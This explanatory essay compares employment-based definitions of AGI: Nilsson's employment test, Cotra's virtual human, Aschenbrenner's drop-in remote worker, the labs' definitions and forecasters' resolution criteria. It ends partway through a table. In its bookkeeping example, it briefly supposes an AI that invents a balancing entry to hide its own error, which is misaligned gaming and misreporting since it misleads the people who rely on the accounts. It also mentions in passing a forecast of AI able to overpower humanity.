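# Drop-in remote worker definitions of AGI and the autonomy they assume

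## What the definition says and the terms needed to read it

One well-known family of definitions describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that could do a remote employee's job. The broader idea is a machine with the range of abilities that people have, unlike a "narrow" system that does one thing well. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives IBM's Deep Blue as a classic example of a narrow system, since it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not apply that skill in any other field until people had substantially reprogrammed it.

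Breadth is hard to measure, and people now use the term AGI for very different machines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalled a panel discussion at which people expected that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can, and that over the following ten it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she pressed some of them on the tension, they backed off and asked what AGI really means. An undated essay, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually do so by lowering the standard for it.

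A definition in terms of employment gives the dispute something firmer to turn on. Employers already know roughly what a job involves, what it costs and whether the person in it is doing acceptable work. The restriction to remote jobs also takes robotics out of the question, since a remote employee acts on the world only through a computer. (It leaves out most jobs too, namely those that somebody has to turn up for.)

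Anyone who states such a definition still has to decide which work it covers, how much help the AI may have, and at what cost and speed the AI must deliver. Katja Grace and her collaborators gave a demanding definition of "high-level machine intelligence" in a 2017 paper on their survey of machine learning researchers. As quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*, it requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This covers all work, including physical work, allows no help, and requires the machines to cost less than people. The essay on testing for AGI is much less demanding. It requires the computer to carry out a work task as well as a skilled human, in the position of a remote worker who has a computer but no webcam. That definition sets a standard of quality but not a price. Price matters because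 an AI that kept a company's books flawlessly for ten times a bookkeeper's salary would be a technical achievement but would not threaten any bookkeeper's job.

### Automatable and automated, task and job

Work is automatable when an existing AI could do it at acceptable cost, and automated when an AI actually does it. Work can be automatable for years before it is automated. A firm may have access to an AI that could keep its books but still employ a bookkeeper because the auditor distrusts the AI, nobody has connected it to the bank, or the owner likes the bookkeeper.

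Forecasters usually ask when jobs will become automatable. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, each participant gave a date by which 99% of currently fully remote jobs would be automatable. The word "currently" fixes the list of jobs, so the question keeps its meaning if some of those jobs vanish and others appear.

Asking whether a job is automatable, rather than whether it has been automated, makes the definition harder to test. Payroll records and hiring figures bear directly on whether firms have automated a job. Showing that a job is automatable takes a trial or a judgment about what would happen if somebody tried. The distinction came up in the comments under *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money. (Leopold is Leopold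 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.) One commenter asked whether a "drop-in" worker meant a service that firms could rent, a system that somebody had demonstrated, or the actual replacement of half of all knowledge workers. He thought the last could take years even with a capable model, because new companies would have to outcompete or buy the old ones.

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as matching a bank statement to a ledger. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person holds, along with responsibility for deciding which of them need doing and answering for the result. A claim about tasks therefore does not establish a claim about jobs. If every job consisted of ten equally large tasks and an AI could do nine of the ten in each, it could do 90% of all tasks but no whole job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Tom Mitchell reached a milder version of this conclusion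 well before the present generation of AI systems, when they scored occupations for their suitability for machine learning. According to MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, they interpreted the scores as pointing to jobs that firms could reorganise, not eliminate. Their assessment of what machines could do is old, but the distinction between tasks and jobs still matters for any definition that starts from a list of tasks and ends with a claim about employees.

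### Reliability, self-correction and independence

An example of a drop-in remote worker would be an AI that replaced a bookkeeper who works from home for a small manufacturer and closes its accounts each month. The bookkeeper matches the bank statement to the ledger, chases missing invoices, records costs that the firm has incurred but not yet paid, checks that the totals agree and sends the result to the finance manager.

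The AI's reliability is the share of its attempts at a task that produce acceptable work. If it closes the books twelve times in a year and the finance manager can use eleven of the results, its reliability at closing is eleven in twelve, or about 92%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as the task. In a single month, the same AI might classify 498 of 500 transactions correctly, or 99.6%, while the two mistakes make that month's accounts unusable. The figure also depends on what counts as acceptable. Most firms would tolerate a train ticket filed under office supplies but not a wrong tax figure.

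Self-correction means noticing and repairing one's own mistakes before someone else does. Suppose the AI enters a supplier payment of $1,240 twice, so the ledger shows $1,240 less cash than the bank does. If the AI traces the difference and reverses the duplicate before it sends the accounts, it has corrected itself, and the month counts as a success because reliability depends only on how an attempt ends. It has not corrected itself if the finance manager finds the duplicate, or if it invents a balancing entry to make the totals agree, which does more damage. A system can therefore reach a given reliability by catching its errors or by making few of them. A manager deciding how to handle the remaining errors needs to know which, because a system that rarely checks its own work gives no warning of them.

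Independence is how long a system works, and which actions it takes, without human instruction, approval or rescue. An AI that stops to ask about every unlabelled receipt has very little independence, even if its accounts are perfect. One that runs for a week, writing to suppliers and paying them without asking, has a great deal, whatever the quality of its accounts. Some stops are not shortcomings, because a human bookkeeper would also have to stop if the firm required a second signature on payments above $10,000.

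"Autonomy" covers reliability, self-correction and independence together. When someone objects that an AI is not autonomous enough for a job, it helps to know which of the three is lacking. A finance manager can make up for poor independence by answering the AI's questions, but if the AI is unreliable, she has to check the accounts herself.

### What "unassisted" can mean

Many definitions add that the AI must do the work unassisted. This condition has three possible readings, and the same AI can meet it on one reading and fail it on another.

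Read strictly, autonomy means that somebody names the job and the AI does it with no help at all. The phrase "unaided machines", used by Grace and her collaborators, lends itself to this reading. But no employee works like that. A new bookkeeper has to be told that the owner runs his private van through the business, or that one customer always settles two invoices with a single transfer. An AI that was told none of this would have to work it out from the records, so the strict reading demands more of the AI than a firm expects of the employee who is supposed to be the standard. A defender can instead rule out only help that comes after the briefing. That is a sensible rule for an examination but an odd description of employment, since employees ask questions all month.

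A milder reading allows the AI the help that a human hire gets, which means onboarding (the context of the organisation and the job), a manager who answers questions, and ordinary review of finished work. This is the usual sense of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that can fill a job done entirely by computer with roughly that much help. The idea goes back at least to Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, who in 2005 called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues adopted his aim as their practical goal for AGI and offered a way to tell teaching a system from re-engineering it. They argued that moving the technology of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, into insurance or call-centre work would require engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score the relevant data by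 hand. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a human each time the person meets a new sort of task.

The sceptical commenter on Manifold expected AI workers by 2027 but thought they would need far more feedback than a new employee does, and that companies would have to rearrange their daily workflow around the models. He imagined files that spell out each role with many example situations, and staff whose job is to correct those files as mistakes come to light, so he bet against the "drop-in" worker. Such files are part of the scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Whether a worker counts as drop-in depends on who builds the scaffolding. If a vendor builds it once and sells the same product to every manufacturer, each customer gets something close to a hire, but if every customer has to build its own, the worker is not drop-in.

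The most permissive reading allows any amount of human help, as long as using the AI still saves money. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40 hours on the monthly close at $40 an hour, and the finance manager reviews her work for 2 hours at $80 an hour. The close costs the firm $1,760. An AI does the same work for $100, but the manager needs 10 hours to review its accounts, so the total is $900. The AI saves money as long as the review takes less than about 21 hours. But it needs five times as much supervision as the bookkeeper, so it is not a drop-in worker, even though it cuts the cost of the close by about half.

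A checked assistant is an AI whose work a person reviews before anyone uses it. Human work is often reviewed too, as when a finance manager reads the accounts an accountant prepares, so a checked assistant differs from a drop-in worker in how much checking it needs compared with a person in the same job. Few one-line definitions give a figure for this.

### Nilsson's employment test and Cotra's virtual human

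The employment standard is older than the remote one. In the same 2005 article, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test." AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage. Nilsson meant jobs of every kind. His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, show a sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and security guard. Only a handful of the jobs in the sample, such as programmer, proofreader and paralegal, could be done remotely.

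Nilsson also changed his mind, within the article, about whether the jobs had to be automated or only automatable. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes the change in a footnote. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided that "we can finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated" and test for the capability instead. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

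He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those things. They do them collectively, though, and no one person does them all. MIRI conceded this while adopting the test as its working definition. It suggested a vocational exam for each economically important job, and allowed that this was a bit unfair because probably no one person could pass them all. It argued that an AI that never tires and hardly forgets could train itself in each skill far faster than a person. The exams would have a different weakness as a measure of employment. A bookkeeping exam shows whether the candidate knows how to close a set of accounts, but very little about whether, three weeks into the month, it would find a duplicate payment it had made.

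The restriction to remote work appears in Cotra's forecasting. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors. Part 1* (2020) tries to estimate when the computing power needed to train a "transformative" AI would become affordable. Transformative here means having an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, defined as making the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. To make the estimate, Cotra needed a picture of what such a system could do. In a 2021 interview about the report with Daniel Filan, she described a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a human worker could do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. With a human as the target, she could use estimates of the brain's computing power as a guide to how large the model would have to be.

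A commenter on the Manifold market tentatively credited Cotra with being the first to articulate the drop-in remote worker as a concept for AGI. The dates support crediting her with the idea, since Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which made the phrase famous, came out later, in 2024. Calling it a concept for AGI is less accurate, because Cotra used "AGI" for a program that does everything a human can do as well as a human can do it. She told Filan that a virtual human seemed sufficient for transformative AI but not quite necessary, since a system with gaps in some places and superhuman skill in others might also be enough. Her description also leaves out the "drop-in" part, since she specified how good, cheap and fast the virtual human would be, but not how much onboarding or supervision its employer would have to provide.

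## The laboratory insiders' version: an AI that can be hired

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) added the "drop-in" element missing from Cotra's description. In June 2024, when models mostly answered one question at a time, he argued that by 2027 they could work alongside people as colleagues.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Half of his argument extrapolates trends in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly three) every year. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by 10,000 over four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, about 100,000, with a range of 1,000 to a million. He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a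 smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

The other half concerns what he called "unhobbling", removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He thought GPT-4 was clever enough for a decent part of many people's jobs, but it had no long-term memory or information about the firm it was working for, and could hardly use a computer. His best evidence that such limits matter came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's agentic tasks, which require a model to act as well as answer, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. OpenAI's released version, which had further training, scored 20%. Better training, tools and scaffolding later raised the score to nearly 40%, still with the same base model.

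Aschenbrenner thought three more improvements of this kind would turn a chatbot into a colleague: onboarding, longer reasoning and the use of a computer.

To explain the onboarding problem, he compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. Such a person is not much use yet but is quite useful a month later. He suggested solving this with a very long context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Context had already grown from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 (a token is a word or part of one) to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a firm could give a model its documents, message history and code all at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned a language that was absent from the internet by using a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its context. Those materials were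 already written down, though, and a new bookkeeper also learns things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always sends its invoices late.

Longer reasoning matters because most useful office work takes hours or weeks. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, and beyond that it tended to get stuck or lose track of the task. A model that could use millions of tokens would have the equivalent of several months to think. It would have to plan, try alternatives and notice its own errors, and he thought a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach it these skills. He conceded that this would need a new kind of training, because the internet contains very few complete records of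 a person's reasoning over a month's work. His conversion from tokens to months measures thinking time rather than work completed, though, and an early mistake can make a whole month's work wrong.

He considered computer use the most straightforward of the improvements. The model would join video calls, send email, read shared documents and work in the firm's own software. Models have become much better at this. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Even the newer model still fails or leaves unfinished a good deal of the work.

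With all three improvements, Aschenbrenner expected "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, go through onboarding like a human hire, message its colleagues on Slack and, given a big project, do the equivalent of a person "going away for weeks to independently complete the project". He thought this would probably require a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, though possibly not much better.

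The argument is strong because it relies little on new discoveries. Models in 2024 could already read long documents, reason for a short while and operate a few tools, and firms already know how to train and manage new staff. Aschenbrenner also observed that a laboratory would have to onboard only one automated AI researcher, which it could then copy. If the same is true of automated bookkeepers, a company with a hundred branches could afford slow, expensive onboarding because it would pay for it only once. He acknowledged that he might be wrong if developers ran out of training data, or if unhobbling stopped short and left the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

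### Three standards in one essay

Aschenbrenner described the AI he was predicting in several ways. The agent above joins one company and completes projects there. Elsewhere he wrote that AI systems would be able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", meaning all jobs that people could do remotely. He defined AGI as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs and "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer".

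These standards differ. An AI that closes a manufacturer's accounts every month after ordinary onboarding is a drop-in remote worker in that job, but it may be useless as a machine learning researcher. An AI that does everything an AI researcher does might be a poor negotiator or debt collector, so it would not automate all remote jobs. The standard of all remote jobs includes AI research, because Aschenbrenner held that researchers at the leading laboratories can do their jobs entirely virtually. It is therefore the hardest of his standards to meet, and AI would fail it if there were even one remote occupation it could not handle.

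He linked the standards with a causal argument. He regarded AI research as fairly straightforward work that consists of reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. Millions of automated researchers, he argued, could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less and then solve whatever still stood in the way of automating everything else. If he is right, the researcher standard matters most, since the others would soon follow. But it tells a manufacturer very little about whether it can hire an AI bookkeeper this year. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later built a threshold in its safety policy around an entry-level researcher.)

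### Why the value might arrive in a jump

Aschenbrenner also argued that models short of a drop-in worker require a lot of "schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure before a firm gets any value from them. A drop-in worker would be far easier to integrate because the firm already has a place for it. He thought it plausible that the schlep would take longer than the unhobbling. In that case, drop-in workers would arrive before firms had made full use of the weaker models, and the economic value of AI might rise suddenly.

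Suppose the manufacturer needs two years to rebuild its monthly close around a model that can match transactions but cannot chase suppliers for invoices. After one year, an AI that can do the bookkeeper's whole job goes on sale. The firm drops the unfinished project and adopts the new AI, and within a few months its gain rises from almost nothing to most of a salary. If thousands of firms did the same at about the same time, the jump would show up across the economy.

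The jump would be smaller if firms found quick ways to use the weaker models, for example by having staff check the output, because much of the gain would have arrived already. It would also be smaller if the supposed drop-in worker itself needed a lot of integration. Aschenbrenner hedged the claim, writing that the increase in value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

### Other definitions from the laboratories

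OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, years before Aschenbrenner wrote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers all work, not just remote work, so an excellent remote worker could fail to meet it. If remote jobs accounted for a third of the value of all work, an AI that did every one of them better than people would still fall short of "most". The Charter is more lenient than Aschenbrenner in another way, since it refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't mention onboarding. A collection of specialised systems that each took engineers a year to install might satisfy it, even though no employer would consider that hiring a worker.

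OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often described AGI as a colleague. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes a 2022 interview in which he said it could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. In a 2023 profile he called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". On one reading, the 2023 description is easier to meet. The median human cannot practise medicine, so an AI could match that person's present skills and still be useless in a clinic. The 2022 description concerns what the AI could learn to do, which makes it closer to Nilsson's educable systems. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the comparison with median humans "a bit offensive", and other critics took Altman to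 mean that AGI would effortlessly replace people of middling skill.

Altman has since used more modest descriptions. PC Gamer quotes him asking readers to imagine a software engineering agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", and then a million of them. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 he was claiming AI could already do the tasks of junior employees and would soon work for days at a time.

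Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a much higher standard of ability when he defined "powerful AI" in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), a definition he repeated word for word in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei requires a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. Krohn (2024) paraphrases him as saying that the model works independently on tasks that take hours, days or even weeks, "like a smart employee would". e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes him on running millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which can work separately or together. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

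Powerful AI goes far beyond what a drop-in worker needs, since an AI could fill most remote jobs without proving an unsolved theorem. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a firmer date. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, in which he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He expected that within 12 to 18 months, or by February to August 2027, AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff who work at a computer.

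Suleyman's forecast is weaker than Aschenbrenner's because it concerns tasks rather than whole jobs. A lawyer who handed most of her tasks to an AI might keep her job and take on more clients. But it is also stronger, because he predicted that the tasks would be automated, not just that they could be. According to TechSpot, he used the phrase "professional-grade AGI" for a model that can do almost everything a human professional does, and said it would let Microsoft sell tools that automate routine tasks for knowledge workers. That description fits a drop-in worker, but an assistant whose work is checked by a person could automate routine tasks too. Because Microsoft sells such tools, there is reason to seek independent evidence for Suleyman's date.

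### How much autonomy each definition assumes

The definitions differ in how much of the required autonomy they state and how much a reader has to infer.

| Definition | Reliability | Self-correction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, drop-in worker | Implied: a firm trusts it with big projects | Stated: it corrects errors and revises its work | Stated: weeks on one project |
| OpenAI, Charter | Implied by "outperform humans" | Not mentioned | Stated as "highly autonomous", with no length of time |
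| Altman, remote or median co-worker | Implied: work an employer would be happy with | Not mentioned | Implied by "coworker" |
| Amodei, powerful AI | Implied by the comparison with a Nobel Prize winner | Implied by long tasks done alone | Stated: hours, days or weeks |
| Suleyman, professional tasks | Implied by "human-level performance" | Implied by "fully automated" | Implied by "fully automated" |

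No entry in the reliability column gives a number. "Human-level" doesn't supply one, because people's error rates vary widely between jobs and employers seldom measure them. The length of a task also means little without a success rate. In his 2026 essay, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability as a sign of rapid progress, which it was. But a firm would not keep an employee who failed half the time, and Aschenbrenner's agent has to complete projects lasting weeks. Even a single 40-hour week is ten times as long as the work in METR's finding.

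Aschenbrenner was the most explicit about self-correction, which an agent needs if it works alone for weeks, because nobody else is there to catch its mistakes. The same reasoning applies to Suleyman's fully automated tasks. Contract drafting is not fully automated if a lawyer reads every contract before it goes out, so the AI has to find its own errors. The Charter leaves open whether an AI must do this, because a system could outperform people on average while leaving its occasional serious mistakes for others to find.

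Independence is ambiguous in a different way, because the time a task takes a person may differ greatly from the time it takes the AI. At the speeds in Amodei's definition, a model could do a 40-hour week's work in between 24 minutes and four hours. Its manager would not have to leave it alone for long, but she would receive a week's work at a time, and several more weeks' worth by the end of the day if she kept assigning it. Somebody would have to decide how much of it to read.

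### Altman's retreat and the claims about Astra

Altman became less attached to the term AGI as models improved. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" and pointed instead to OpenAI's five levels of progress, any of which, he said, some people would call AGI (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). Later that month he tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, writing, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025).

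But Windows Central later reported him claiming that AGI might already have "whooshed by". In an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, he said that many people would call existing models AGI. He proposed superintelligence as the next milestone, meaning systems that run companies, laboratories and countries better than any person can. The same summary noted that the models could not recognise what they lacked, learn it overnight and come back better. That is a serious gap by his 2022 standard, which was a remote co-worker who could learn to be a doctor.

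OpenAI's official language has changed as well. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the principles the company published in April put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had. In another statement, OpenAI wrote that people become more important as AI grows more capable, because they set direction and apply judgment. This is compatible with "highly autonomous systems" if the systems carry out work autonomously and people choose the work. But it suggests that OpenAI expects its customers to manage AI for some time yet.

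On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman had called AGI poorly defined and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

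Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and declared in a September post that AGI had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* pointed out that he had already declared this in March. Brockman replied to the September post that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". A definition that set a threshold would single out one of the three. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of such claims, objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus said Astra met only one or two points of his own ten-point definition.

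The most striking result in Astra's favour came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard set-up, which discards that reasoning. The higher figure is arguably the better guide for an employer, who would have no reason to discard a worker's earlier reasoning. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said that even the higher score was not proof of AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

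OpenAI designed Astra to fill routine gaps in its instructions from context and to ask a question when a missing detail could materially affect the outcome, which is roughly what a manager wants from a new employee. Business Standard reported that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Given those scores, a firm that hired Astra would still want somebody to check its work.

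## The forecasters' versions: shares of remote jobs, test batteries and market rules

Jensen Huang could declare twice in one year that AGI had arrived because he had never stated what would count. But forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, so that other people can check a predicted date afterwards and two people who give different dates are disagreeing about the same event.

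Good criteria are hard to write because what is easiest to check usually isn't what people want to know. Anyone can look up an exam score, but someone has to judge whether an AI could keep a firm's books.

### 99% of remote jobs

In a November 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, or late 2027. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Erdil, of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave 40. The moderator admitted that the question was a very imperfect stand-in for what worried them, but thought it good enough to show that they really disagreed.

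The 99% standard is more forgiving than "all remote jobs", since AI could still be unable to do ten jobs in every thousand. The three forecasters did not specify whether to count jobs by the number of people in them or by their wages, or how much the AI could cost. They also used "automatable" in one place and "automated" in another. In a later comment, Kokotajlo separated the two. He expected that AI would first be able to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023, then be able to overpower humanity, then be able to do 99% of all tasks, and only later actually do them. He guessed that the first three would fall within one year. But his comment was about tasks, which are an easier standard than whole jobs.

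Much of the argument between Cotra and Kokotajlo was about how well AI would handle situations it had not met in training. Cotra thought that models were poor at learning new skills from material they were given, and that they behaved erratically on strange inputs. Kokotajlo replied that models could make errors as long as they noticed and recovered from enough of them to keep making progress. Cotra agreed, but doubted that four years would be long enough. Erdil questioned the model of AI progress based on computing power that the other two relied on, giving it a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI, which pushed his date much later.

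None of them stated how long the AI would have to work alone. A reader who doubted Kokotajlo's date tried to infer this from the 99% figure, using the example of a software project that takes a skilled engineer a week. He argued that such projects might make up less than 1% of remote jobs, but that more than 1% of remote jobs surely need at least that much ability, so an AI that could do 99% of remote jobs would have to be able to complete the project.

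Kokotajlo later proposed a narrower question as a possible bet with Erdil. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, and he had many ideas for machine learning experiments. He asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to build and run those experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. He expected this within four years, and he understood Erdil to think it unlikely within fifteen. The question describes a drop-in worker for one job with one manager, and Kokotajlo could judge for himself whether the AI met it.

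### What the three have written since

Looking back on 2024, Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median year for AGI. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland also said that so much detail has a drawback, because a specific forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one. Kokotajlo later judged that the early milestones in the sequence he had sketched in the 2023 dialogue had arrived a few months behind his dates.

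Cotra's estimate moved a long way towards Kokotajlo's. She wrote that her timelines had become similar to those of a colleague who put his at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. With the dialogue's figures of 13 and 4 years, that is about seven years, which points to early 2031. The main reason was that AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and that hadn't appeared.

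In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which Sharmake reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erdil halved his figure, giving a median of about 20 years to the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. Full automation is a harder standard than 99%, so if he meant it literally, his estimate for 99% had fallen by more than half.

Erdil argued that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so he used economic measures instead. Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so remote-capable work in the US is worth about $7.4 trillion a year. He put the world total at roughly $20 trillion, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in poorer countries. He then estimated when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would reach that sum. This would take seven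 or eight years if revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but centuries if it kept rising by the same amount every quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil preferred a projection between these, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

Growth has not slowed to that linear pace. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $96 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach an annual $20 trillion in just under six years. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, it would take about fifteen. As Erdil argued, the forecast still depends mostly on how much one assumes growth will slow.

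A commenter on the repost objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what goes into AI, not the work it does. The $20 trillion figure is also a problem, because if an AI charged $100 for a monthly close that used to cost $1,600 in a bookkeeper's time, it could do every such close in the world and earn only a sixteenth of the wages. Erdil's partial answer is that he expected AI workers to be expensive at first. He pointed out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at work such as online research, and he thought the advantage would keep shrinking as AI took on harder jobs. On that view, AI would at first cost nearly as much as the people it replaced.

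### Every task, the 90th percentile and the top expert

Other forecasters have varied the wording, usually by changing how good the AI has to be. The phrase "unaided machines", which Grace and her collaborators used in 2017, comes from the surveys of AI Impacts, the research group she leads. When the group surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The group also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and had no settled view of when machines could replace people.

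The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asks about an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An employer needs much less than this, since nine in ten working bookkeepers fall below the 90th percentile in their own occupation. In the institute's June 2026 update, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the strong forecasters. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is underestimating progress.

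The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, uses several milestones. Its "automated coder" could replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI, which makes it a drop-in worker for one occupation. Its "top-expert-dominating AI" would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Cotra used a similar standard in her interview with 80,000 Hours, and credited it to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. She described an AI that was better than the best virologists at remote virology tasks, than the best engineers at remote software tasks, and so on through every field. She thought it would probably arrive in the early 2030s. That is close to her revised date for 99% of remote jobs, although being better than every expert sounds like a far higher standard. The gap might be small in practice if AI improves quickly from the level of an ordinary professional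 to that of the best one.

These definitions specify the quality of the work in detail but barely cover who manages it. An AI could beat the best accountant at every task it was given and still need someone to assign the tasks. AI Impacts is the exception, because "unaided" rules out help. Cotra has since taken up a stricter standard of independence, "self-sufficient AI", which could keep growing its own population if every human died. This goes well beyond remote work, because it requires machines that can run factories and repair their own hardware. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought such AI was nearly imminent and Lee thought it might never happen.

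### Metaculus: passing a set of tests

Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, list tests that an AI has to pass, so nobody has to judge whether it could hold a job. The first is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The second, on the "first general AI system", is harder to satisfy.

| Area | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
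|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test of the kind needed for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which expert judges try to expose the AI |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences that are ambiguous without common sense | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large multiple-choice exam (MMLU) |
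| Problem solving | A score in the top quarter on the SAT mathematics exam, read from images of its pages, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems (from a set called APPS) solved at the first try |
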